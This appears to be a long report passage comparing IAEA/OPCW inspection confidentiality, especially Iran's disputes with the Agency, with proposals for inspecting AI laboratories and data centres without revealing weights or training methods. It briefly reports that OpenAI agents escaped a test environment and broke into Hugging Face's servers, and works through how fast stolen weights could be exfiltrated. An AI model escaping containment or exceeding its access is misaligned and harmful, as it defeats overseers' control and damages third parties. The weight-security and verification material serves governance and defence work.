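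The May report also led to a dispute over intelligence that governments had given to the Agency. Iran claimed that the report's main assessments were worthless because they came entirely from Israeli documents. It also complained that it had never seen some of the material. When the Agency mentioned photographs of a warehouse site at Turquzabad, near Tehran, Iran replied that it would have explained them if the Agency had shared them. An agency that promises secrecy to its informants can't always show the accused state the evidence. If the Agency did withhold the photographs, Iran's complaint is fair, because a state can hardly rebut a photograph it has not seen. But an Israeli source would not by itself make the evidence false. The Agency had also found uranium particles at Turquzabad, which Iran attributed to sabotage.

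### The Fordow pages

A mistake by two inspectors gave Iran a better-documented grievance. On 14 May 2025 they inspected Fordow using its design information questionnaire, the form in which a state describes a plant's layout and equipment. They should have left the form in the Agency's working area at the plant, but they took some pages to Vienna. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Agency returned the pages on 26 May and wrote to Iran the next day that it regretted the "oversight".

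The Agency says that the pages described part of the plant's interior but contained nothing that compromised its security, and that there was therefore no breach of confidentiality. Iran wrote in August that the inspectors had breached the safeguards agreement, and withdrew its acceptance of both. The Agency called the withdrawal unjustified and said that both inspectors were experienced. Iran did not have to prove a breach, because the agreement lets a state object to an inspector at any time.

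Under the OPCW's rules, the inspectors would probably have violated their duties even if nothing leaked, because these pages were away from the plant for up to 12 days. The IAEA may have a similar rule, but it has not published its procedures for breaches. Outsiders could therefore see neither the standard by which the IAEA was judging its own staff nor the pages on which it based its judgment.

Iran's timing suggests that it also wanted a bargaining advantage. It objected eleven weeks after the Agency's letter, on the same day it proposed new terms for inspections. But the United States had bombed Fordow in the meantime, less than four weeks after the pages came back. No published evidence connects the pages with the attack, and inspectors had already visited the plant many times. Still, a few missing pages about the inside of Fordow must have looked much more serious to the Iranian government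 in August than in May.

### The claim that inspections guided the attacks

Iranian officials have made the far graver allegation that information from the Agency reached Israel and helped it bomb nuclear sites and kill nuclear scientists. *Iran Formally Ends Cairo Agreement After IAEA Resolution Presses Iran for Transparency*, by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, reports one such claim, made in November 2025 by Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization. He said that when Israel struck a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, "only the laboratory room was targeted". He added that the Agency had helped to equip this room, and that only misuse of the Agency's information could explain such precision.

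The Agency's published reports are consistent with some of this. Inspectors had access to the Fuel Plate Fabrication Plant, apparently the one Eslami meant, on 9 June 2025. The attacks began four days later and damaged the plant, according to satellite images. But inspectors had not been back inside by the Agency's September report, and satellite images can't show whether the attackers were aiming at one room.

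The recent visit is also weak evidence of a leak. According to figures in Iran's own rebuttal, the Agency carried out 493 inspections in Iran in 2024, more than one a day, so almost any attack on a major declared plant would have followed a recent inspection. Inspectors were at Fordow on 10 June and at a pilot enrichment plant on 11 June.

The attacks also hit workshops that made centrifuge parts, including the one at Karaj. Iran had not allowed the Agency to verify that work since February 2021. The attackers must have relied on old information about these places or had another source. A government with good sources on the workshops could well have had sources at the fuel plant too. NIAC itself suggests informants or the hacking of Iranian systems as possible explanations. It reports the allegation about the killed scientists without giving evidence.

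Part of Iran's claim is true even if nobody leaked anything. Israel is a member of the IAEA, so, like other members, it can read the restricted reports on GovAtom. The United States, which bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, sits on the Board. Both countries could therefore learn from the Agency how many cascades each plant had and how much enriched uranium Iran held. Iran alleges that they also received information from the inspectors' unpublished files, but nobody has published evidence of that.

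In its September 2025 reports, the Agency responded to the attacks more than to the accusation, and repeated Grossi's position that nuclear facilities "must never be attacked". The Agency also offered to discuss changing its methods to take account of Iran's security concerns, as long as the changes were consistent with the safeguards agreement.

### The suspension of cooperation

Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the Agency on 2 July 2025, about a week after the attacks ended. Under the law, cooperation could resume only if Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. The Agency replied that a state cannot suspend a safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It had already stopped its work in Iran because of the danger, and had withdrawn all its inspectors by the end of June.

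Iran and the Agency then negotiated over how inspections might resume. Iran proposed that the Agency request each inspection of an undamaged facility separately. For damaged facilities, Iran would send a report within a month and only then discuss further cooperation. This would have let Iran control what the Agency learned about the effects of the bombing. The Agency wanted to keep to the existing agreement, and asked for updated design information and special reports on the enriched uranium at the damaged sites.

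Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure in Cairo on 9 September. On 20 November the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, for a resolution urging Iran to comply fully, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement. Davenport (2025) notes in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. Iranian officials argued that the bombed plants had become military and security zones, and that admitting inspectors would compromise Iran's security.

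Both sides hardened their positions after the new attacks of February 2026. In June the Board again insisted that Iran could not suspend its agreement unilaterally, in a resolution the IAEA published the same day. In August Eslami said that inspectors could not visit damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for inspections under wartime conditions, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

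Iran's main stated reason for refusing inspections is the threat of attack. Its complaints about confidentiality are secondary but connected to that threat, because an inspector at a bombed plant would see which rooms had survived, which machines still worked and where the uranium was. The Agency needs this information for its accounts, but an air force would also need it to decide whether to attack again.

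### The accusations of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 Anadolu Agency's *İran* reported an interview Eslami gave to the Russian broadcaster RT, after President Trump threatened to attack a mountain site in Iran. Eslami accused Grossi of effectively becoming one of Iran's enemies and passing information to the others. He said this abused an international organisation's powers and exposed weaknesses in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

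In the published accounts of the interview, Eslami did not identify a document, a date or a recipient. The Agency did not immediately respond, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). It is hard to see what recent information about the bombed plants Grossi could have passed on, because Iran had not let inspectors into any of them since the attacks of June 2025. The Agency told member states in November that it did not know the exact location of the new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

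Iran raised a more concrete worry in a letter to the Agency. Newsday reports that the United States had recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran asked the Agency to make sure that nobody disclosed, misused or exploited the information the Agency held. The request was reasonable, because the reward is large enough to tempt an underpaid official in any country, and a former inspector's memory of a plant may still be valuable after the inspections have stopped. The offer is not evidence that anyone at the Agency has accepted it.

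The public learned of Iran's plea for confidentiality from the Agency's confidential report of 13 November, which the Associated Press saw the day it was circulated. In it, the Agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back, and said it could resume work at short notice. Five days later, Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026) reported Grossi as saying that the Agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was, and that Iran now linked the inspectors' return to a wider agreement.

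### Who could settle these disputes

No independent body can examine the files of both sides. The Secretariat investigates complaints about its own staff. If a state accuses the Director General, as Iran has done, the Secretariat has nobody above him to investigate. The Board could, but its members receive the reports that leak, and in June 2026 it commended Grossi's work as professional, independent and impartial, so Iran would have little reason to trust its verdict.

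Iran could take some disputes with the IAEA to arbitration. The model safeguards agreement lets either side take a dispute about the agreement's meaning to an arbitral tribunal, but not a dispute about the Board's finding that it cannot verify a state's material. A tribunal could decide whether the Board needs Iran's consent to publish a report, since that depends mostly on the agreement's text. No such case has become public, although Gharibabadi promised legal action in 2020. Iran may have doubted that it would win or found the grievance more useful than a ruling.

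The commission that Iran proposed could help with some of the factual disputes. Its members could read the Fordow pages and judge whether they endangered the plant. They could also privately examine the Agency's evidence that Iran had collected Agency documents. They would probably make less progress on the press leaks. Download records would show who had opened a report, but that could be hundreds of people in dozens of governments, all entitled to read it. The Agency could give each user a slightly different copy, so that a leaked page could be traced to its source, but this would not work if a journalist only described the report. If the commission did trace a leak to a diplomat, it would still depend on the diplomat's government to act. The OPCW's Confidentiality Commission is not an encouraging precedent, because it has probably never heard a real dispute.

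A commission would be even less able to settle the claim that Agency information guided the attacks. It could search the Agency's records for a suspicious message or download, but finding none would not rule out that someone passed on the information in conversation. Only Israel knows how it chose its targets, and it has no reason to disclose this.

The attacks also mean that any mistake could do more harm. When Iran complained in 2005, the main danger from a leaked report was diplomatic embarrassment or the loss of a commercial secret, and an attack was only a possibility. Now a leak about the location of surviving uranium could lead to an air strike within days. Better protection against leaks would not remove this danger, because the United States would receive the report lawfully as a member of the Board. The Agency could confirm that it had found all 440.9 kg without telling the Board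 where, but governments that doubted the figure would then have to trust the Secretariat.

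## Would these confidentiality rules be enough for model weights and training methods?

Iran's government fears that a leak from inspectors could help an air force choose targets. A government that opened its AI laboratories to inspectors would instead fear that a leak could give a rival a finished model. The OPCW and the IAEA wrote their rules for secrets that take a long time to exploit, such as a chemical process or a centrifuge design. Model weights and training methods differ from these secrets and from each other.

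### How AI secrets compare with industrial ones

In the best-known theft of a centrifuge design, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took designs home to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistani engineers then had to buy special parts abroad and learn to run the machines, so they could not enrich much uranium until the 1980s. But the design stayed useful for decades. Khan's network later sold it to Iran, which based its IR-1 centrifuge on it and was still running thousands of IR-1s in 2025.

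| | Chemical process | Centrifuge design | Model weights | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much must leak | The recipe and operating conditions | Detailed drawings and material specifications | Nearly the whole file | Sometimes one sentence |
| Delay before a thief benefits | Months or years, to build or adapt a plant | Years | Hours or days, with suitable chips | Weeks or months, until the next training run |
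| Can the owner reverse the loss? | Partly, if a court bans the copied product | No, but export controls can slow the thief | No | No, and the owner may never find out |
| How long it stays valuable | Often decades | Decades | Perhaps two years commercially, longer for misuse | Until rivals discover it or something better |

A thief needs almost all of a model's weights, because a network with large parts missing would produce nonsense. But anyone with the complete file and suitable chips can run the model the same day, including a criminal group that could never have done the research, data collection and training needed to build it.

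The owner can't get leaked weights back either. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish describe two such leaks. Meta meant to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but somebody posted it on 4chan, a public message board, a week after the announcement. In January 2024 a model with 70 billion weights leaked from the French company Mistral, apparently through an employee of a company that Mistral had shared it with. Mistral's chief executive responded by suggesting that the page hosting the model should credit Mistral.

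A training method can be revealed by much less information than model weights can. A researcher who hears that a rival made training far cheaper by changing the order of its data knows what to try next. Even hearing that an idea failed is useful, because the researcher can then skip it. Using a leaked method still takes chips, data and skilled staff, so it mostly helps the few organisations that can already train advanced models. Those are the organisations that a government worried about a rival power would want to keep it from.

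AI secrets also age faster. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the Chemical Weapons Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. A stolen model would therefore lose much of its commercial value within about two years. But it would remain just as dangerous, because a model that can help somebody make a pathogen can still do so after its owner has released a better one.

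### Two terabytes and one page

A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. At 1 megabit a second, copying it over a network connection would take 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 185 days. At 1 gigabit a second, it would take 16,000 seconds, or just under four and a half hours.

A developer can therefore protect weights by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this. A thief could shorten the transfer by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight, the transfer would take 46 days on the slow connection and 67 minutes on the fast one, though the model would usually work a little worse. A thief inside the building could avoid the network by copying the weights onto a pocket-sized drive, which can hold 2 terabytes.

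An inspector without a drive or a network connection could not realistically steal the weights. A screen with room for 10,000 characters could show 2,500 weights at four characters each, so a trillion weights would fill 400 million screens. Photographing one screen every second, day and night, would take almost 13 years.

A page describing a training method is about 3,000 characters long, so it would cross the slow connection in about a fortieth of a second. An inspector could also memorise it within an hour. A limit strict enough to block that page would also block any report the inspector needed to send.

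### Security levels for weights

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights. A developer reaches a level if it could probably stop attackers of a certain strength. Level 1 should stop an amateur, and level 2 a professional hacker looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop a criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable intelligence services, and level 5 their top-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 people and a budget of $1 billion.

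RAND judged that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that developers would need government help to do so. Companies have since built on the scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used it to recommend how strongly to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Anthropic's May 2025 security measures were mainly meant to stop non-state attackers, and were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers.

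An AI treaty between rival powers would have to assume a level 5 attacker, because each party would have an intelligence service and a strong interest in the other's models. If inspectors took a copy of the weights to their headquarters, the headquarters would need the same protection as the data centre. The OPCW's headquarters would be a poor place to keep a copy, because Russian officers have tried to enter the organisation's wireless network from a car park.

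Smaller organisations face the same problem. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that let them run public models at its expense. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

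RAND's scale is for weights. A developer at level 5 could still lose a training method when a researcher changes jobs.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Outsiders already examine AI companies' secrets, but by invitation rather than under a treaty. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

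Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish their evidence and conclusions. The evaluators are in effect a human information barrier, but unlike the OPCW's restricted software, they remember the data afterwards.

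METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the terms of the review. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

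METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers can examine only part of the case for this. The published benchmark analysis gives a rate of 1.9 times the earlier one, but Bot Mutiny notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may well be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't tell which is correct.

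METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review from earlier in the year, lost much less to redaction. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from any redactions the report disclosed, none of the companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. That review was about whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The autumn review was about how quickly Anthropic's research was advancing and why, which is hard to explain without discussing how the company trains its models. The difference in subject probably explains most of the difference in redactions.

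Redaction did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. METR drew on a private version of Anthropic's August report for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic in November for the report without its redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that reasons for not publishing information do not justify withholding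 it from a committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is sound, and the OPCW makes the same one when it sends Highly Protected declarations to every member state. But if the missing pages describe training methods, any politician or clerk who reads them could repeat the secret in a sentence. As a compromise, the committee could choose an expert to read the report at Anthropic's offices, much as IAEA inspectors read sensitive drawings at an enrichment plant.

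### The dismissals at OpenAI

People inside a company may also disagree about what they can tell an evaluator. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan 2026, Associated Press) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what information was involved or who had received it.

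The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, made public in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

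Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send something the permission does not cover. A company can also enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. As with the Douma documents, outsiders can't tell how serious the breach was without seeing the information, and OpenAI has good reason not to publish it if it is sensitive.

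The OPCW and IAEA rules would not have settled this case, because they mostly bind inspectors and other Secretariat staff. They give little protection to an employee of an inspected company who tells an inspector too much. An AI inspectorate would depend on company employees more than a chemical one does, because its evidence would often come from people explaining code and experiments rather than from pipes and tanks. An AI agreement should therefore specify which questions staff may answer without first asking their managers, and let somebody other than the employer decide whether an answer revealed too much.

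### Testing the rules one by one

Most of the two organisations' rules would protect weights fairly well, but few would protect a training method without changes.

| Rule | Model weights | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Storage on site | Carries over | Fails, because inspectors remember |
| Need-to-know | Carries over | Needs separate teams for each state |
| Notice of staff clearance | Carries over | Needs a right to refuse |
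| Classification by the owner | Carries over | Needs an end date and limits on redaction |
| Secrecy agreements | Carry over | Need a paid break before work for a rival |
| Reports to all member states | Carry over only if they leave the weights out | Fail if they describe the method |
| Punishment after the fact | Deters theft but can't undo it | Often fails for lack of proof |
| No liability | Leaves the loss with the owner | Leaves the loss with the owner |

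**Storage on site** would protect weights the most. Developers could protect a model by only letting evaluators send it questions, but Volkov and colleagues consider this too limited for a good audit, partly because it makes the model's inner workings almost impossible to study. They suggest letting auditors work with the full model in a secure reading room, after guards take the auditors' phones and other belongings at the door. A cheaper option is a locked-down laptop with only a screen and keyboard and no way to attach a drive. Anthropic has adopted part of this approach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR evaluators use company equipment and workspace.

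A reading room makes it hard for an auditor to take out a file, but the auditor still leaves with whatever they can remember.

**Need-to-know** works for weights because almost nobody at an inspectorate's headquarters would need a copy. For methods, it only reduces the number of people who could reveal them. The IAEA's practice of having one group examine everything about a country would be riskier for AI, particularly if the same analysts covered several countries, because an analyst who knew the best ideas of three competing laboratories would know more than any of them. Separate teams for each state would prevent this, but they would be less likely to notice if one state's account of its training was implausible compared with the others'.

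The OPCW's 30-day notice of staff clearance would give a government time to check an employee's background. The government should also have a right to refuse the employee, as in the draft biological weapons protocol. That right could block inspections, because many of the people who understand advanced training have worked for one of the competing companies or live in one of the rival states. The IAEA lets its Director General report repeated refusals to the Board, and that remedy would be worth copying. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they evaluate, which protects their independence. Barring them from holding shares in that company's competitors would do more to protect secrets.

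**Classification by the owner** is simple for weights, which belong at the highest level. It is harder for methods, because one number in a table of settings may be worth more than the rest of the report. An inspectorate would need to apply the OPCW's rule that a summary can be more sensitive than its sources, and METR's trouble with describing the redactions suggests that this would happen often. The OPCW's indefinite classifications make less sense for secrets that become outdated within two years. An AI inspectorate could declassify most information after, say, three years unless the owner gave a reason to wait.

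Owners also should not be able to decide what inspectors may report by labelling information confidential. Anthropic had the final say over non-public facts in METR's assessment, whereas OPCW inspectors have the final say over compliance-related facts in their preliminary findings. A company that invites an evaluator can reasonably insist on Anthropic's terms, but under a treaty they would let a state delete the evidence of its own violation. METR's right to say that its conclusions depend on redacted evidence would still be a useful addition to the OPCW's rules.

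**Secrecy agreements** would have to withstand much stronger financial incentives to break them. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that the OPCW limits its staff to seven years of service and already loses expertise as a result. If an AI inspectorate had the same limit, inspectors who had seen several companies' methods would regularly leave to look for work, and the best-paid jobs would be at those companies' competitors.

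A former inspector could break the agreement without meaning to, because someone who has seen which approach works can't easily forget it when a new employer asks what to try next. AI secrets lose their value quickly, so a paid break between jobs is practical. If an inspectorate had 100 inspectors and each served seven years, about 14 would leave every year. Paying each one $500,000 to stay out of the industry for a year would cost about $7 million, less than a tenth of the OPCW's annual budget. At $3 million each, it would cost about $43 million, which is probably too much. A year would also be too short for the slower AI development cycles.

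**Reports to all member states** would be the hardest OPCW rule to carry over to AI. The rule works for chemicals because a declaration can leave out the recipe. An AI declaration could likewise list hardware and leave out what runs on it. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes that developers report the chips, memory and networking equipment in each data centre to a central authority, which would keep the lists confidential as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Krawec thinks this would be hard now because no such authority exists. The IAEA's approach is better here, but its restricted reports regularly reach the press. A report on an AI dispute would therefore have to be safe to leak, even if the Secretariat meant it only for governments.

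**Punishment after the fact** is slow. The dispute over the OPCW's penalty for Whelan lasted about six years, or three to twelve of the AI cycles described by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. A court could still punish somebody who copied weights, because the transfer may leave a record and the stolen file can be compared with the original. It is much harder to prove that a method was leaked, because a rival using the same technique can say that its own researchers thought of it, and this will often be true.

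Under the OPCW's no-liability rule, an AI company would bear its own losses if its secrets leaked, as a pesticide firm does now. Abolishing the rule would help very little, because the inspectorate could never afford to pay. Governments could instead promise to compensate their own companies, since they agreed to the inspections. Companies would then have less reason to resist inspections, but compensation would not restore a country's lead over a rival.

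### The case for deterrence and reputation

These weaknesses matter less if inspectors rarely want to leak, and there are good reasons to think they rarely do. There is no publicly known case of an OPCW inspector leaking a factory's process or an IAEA inspector leaking a centrifuge design. METR also has a strong incentive to keep companies' secrets, because they give it access voluntarily and one careless disclosure could end its access to all of them. The leaks that Volkov and colleagues describe did not come from auditors. Mistral's model, for example, leaked after the company shared it with business partners.

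Inspectors would also add very little to a risk that AI companies already accept. If 1,000 employees know parts of a company's training methods, ten inspectors increase the number of people who could leak them by 1%. Employees regularly move to competitors and take what they know with them. Companies tolerate this, so they can hardly argue that a few inspectors with clearances, signed agreements and no shares in their rivals would ruin them.

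This argument is convincing for a company worried about ordinary competitors, but weaker for a government worried about another government. The two organisations' clean record doesn't rule out leaks that nobody noticed. Concern for reputation also restrains an organisation more than an employee who is about to leave, and it would not restrain a spy at all. An intelligence service that placed one inspector on the right team could learn a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars without copying a file. A state can protect a training method from such an inspector only by arranging the inspection so that he never sees it.

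## Inspecting AI data centres without revealing weights or methods

Several research groups have designed inspections of AI data centres in which no inspector sees a model's weights or training code. Machines inside the building process the secret information, and the inspectors leave with a count, a sealed record or a yes-or-no answer. How much these designs can protect depends on the treaty rule being checked, because some rules require inspectors to learn far more than others.

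### Rules that need little disclosure and rules that need a lot

| Treaty rule | What inspectors must establish | What the state can hide | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number of chips | How many AI chips a site has, and that none leave | Everything the chips compute | Counting and sealing nuclear material |
| Limit on the computation used in training | How much work the chips did, and of what kind | Weights, data and code | Measuring uranium entering and leaving a plant |
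| Required property of a finished model | Whether the model passes an agreed test | Weights, and the score behind the result | A green or red light for plutonium |
| Ban on a training method | Whether the training code uses it | Only what an automated reviewer can keep to itself | Chemical analysis in restricted mode |

Checking a limit on the number of chips would reveal the least about weights and training methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Inspectors could do this now. They would not need passwords, and the operator could log off computers and cover equipment, as the host of an OPCW challenge inspection may.

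Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that report their location. Servers at known places send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. The inspectors would learn only the chip's rough position. However, somebody who extracted the chip's secret key could make another machine answer in its place.

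Even a chip count gives a rival some information. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that monitoring data can show how quickly a state could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. The state cannot hide the number of chips, because that is what the rule limits. It is in the same position as a chemical firm whose main secret is how much it produces.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Inspectors can enforce such a limit without knowing what a model learns. Scher and Thiergart favour using slow cables to connect groups of chips to the outside. The chips in a group of, say, 128 would have fast connections to one another, but the group's outside link would be fast enough only for text, and too slow for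 the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables without asking for code, much as IAEA inspectors check the pipes in a centrifuge hall without removing the rotors from their casings. New training techniques that need less communication between chips would weaken this method.

The operator could instead keep a register of what every chip did, let inspectors test samples of it, and show that the chip time missing from the register is too short for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days it could perform about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the register accounts for 98% of that capacity, the other 2% is about 10²⁴ operations, which is enough for a training run at the lowest proposed limit but only a thousandth of the highest.

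An electricity meter would be a less intrusive check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much hidden work such a meter could rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole declared capacity. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work under the tightest restrictions, the share they could not rule out fell to 5.9%. If the same share applied to the data centre above, inspectors could not rule out about 3 × 10²⁴ hidden operations a month.

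Inspectors have to test a finished model to check its properties, such as whether it can help somebody make a pathogen. If a training method is banned, a person or a program has to read the training code to check that the developer isn't using it.

### Hashes of models, data and logs

Most of the proposals use hash commitments. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a short code, called a hash, which is often 64 characters long. Changing one number in a model's weights changes the hash completely, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. If an operator gives inspectors a model's hash, it can't later pass off a different model as the same one. The inspectors can take the hash off site without learning any of the weights.

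If a file of training settings contains only a few choices, an inspector could work them out by hashing every plausible combination until one matched the operator's hash. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping the number secret. This precaution matters most for training methods, because the whole secret may be a single line.

A hash serves much the same purpose as the sealed container in which a chemical plant keeps its process diagram for the next inspection team. But a jointly owned seal also shows if the plant has removed the diagram, whereas an operator can delete a hashed file. An agreement would therefore have to treat a missing file as a failed inspection.

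Operators can also hash the intermediate results of a computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt a model whose weights they can't see. It divides the model's layers into blocks and gives the customer hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. The customer can later ask a secure processor to recompute a small part of the work and check the result against the hashes.

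### Monitored cables and one-way links

A hash can show that a record has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was accurate in the first place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes that a device outside the operator's control make the record. The device is a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. It hashes all the traffic and sends the inspectors only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself in case the inspectors ask about it.

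The operator will worry that the gateway also sends out secrets. The design therefore uses optical splitters, which contain no electronics and divide the light in a fibre into two copies. One copy of each outgoing message goes to the operator, who recomputes the hashes to confirm that the gateway has sent nothing else. The operator's equipment also retransmits the messages on a fixed schedule, so that the gateway can't hide a signal in their timing. The inspectors get a copy of each retransmitted message to check that the operator hasn't altered it.

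Internet traffic includes some random numbers, and whoever chooses them could hide messages in them. The gateway replaces them with jointly generated numbers. Each side's device picks a secret number and shows the other a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because the hash commits each side to its number before it sees the other's.

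Inspectors also have to send requests into the building. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft that extends the gateway design, describes a one-way link for this, with a laser at the inspectors' end and only a light sensor at the other. The operator can watch the fibre for any light coming back.

Unlike IAEA inspectors, who can view their cameras' pictures, these inspectors would hold a complete record that they can't read.

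### Rerunning samples out of sight

Someone eventually has to compare the hashes with the real data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes doing this in a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. The inspected state would send its records there in encrypted form. Machines would check that the records matched the hashes, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

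Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the hashes. The first uses hardware on the network, similar to the gateway. The second uses confidential computing, a feature of some leading AI chips that keeps data secret while the chip processes it and lets outsiders confirm which program the chip ran. States could use both, so that a flaw in one would not defeat the whole system.

Cankaya's draft puts the checking room inside the inspected data centre, so that confidential data never leaves the centre, even encrypted. The room would contain at least three small computer clusters: one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. Optical splitters would send the same data to each cluster, and nothing would leave the room unless all the clusters agreed.

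The OPCW leaves process diagrams at the plant for the same reason. A shared site would need fewer guards and less equipment than a room in every data centre, but a single break-in could expose several states' secrets.

### One inspection, from declaration to verdict

Suppose two rival states agree that their large data centres will run only approved models and will not train new ones without notice. One of them declares a site with 20,000 chips and supplies a plan of its cables and the hashes of three approved models. The inspection described below is based mainly on Cankaya's draft.

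On their first visit, inspectors count the chips, trace the cables and install the gateway. They also place sensors that raise an alarm if the machines communicate by radio or sound. Before the visit, staff cover whatever the inspectors do not need to see.

The data centre then runs normally. A customer sends a question and a model returns an answer. The gateway hashes a slice of traffic that includes the question and answer, without identifying either. Both states record when the hash arrives. The operator keeps the traffic and lists which hashes belong to which jobs.

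A month later, the inspecting state picks 3,000 hashes at random and sends them in over the one-way link. The operator loads the matching traffic into the checking room, along with the model weights and the settings needed to repeat the work. Each cluster recomputes the hashes, reruns the model on the same questions and compares the answers with the recorded ones. It also checks that the model is on the approved list and that nobody used it for a forbidden purpose.

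If the clusters' results all show that the records comply, one short message leaves the room, containing the hashes and a statement of compliance.

| Step | What the inspectors take away | Counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Chip numbers, cable plan and three hashes | OPCW declaration of quantities | The hashes commit the state without revealing the models |
| First visit | A confirmed count | IAEA check of a plant against its design | Chips fail and need replacing far more often than plant equipment |
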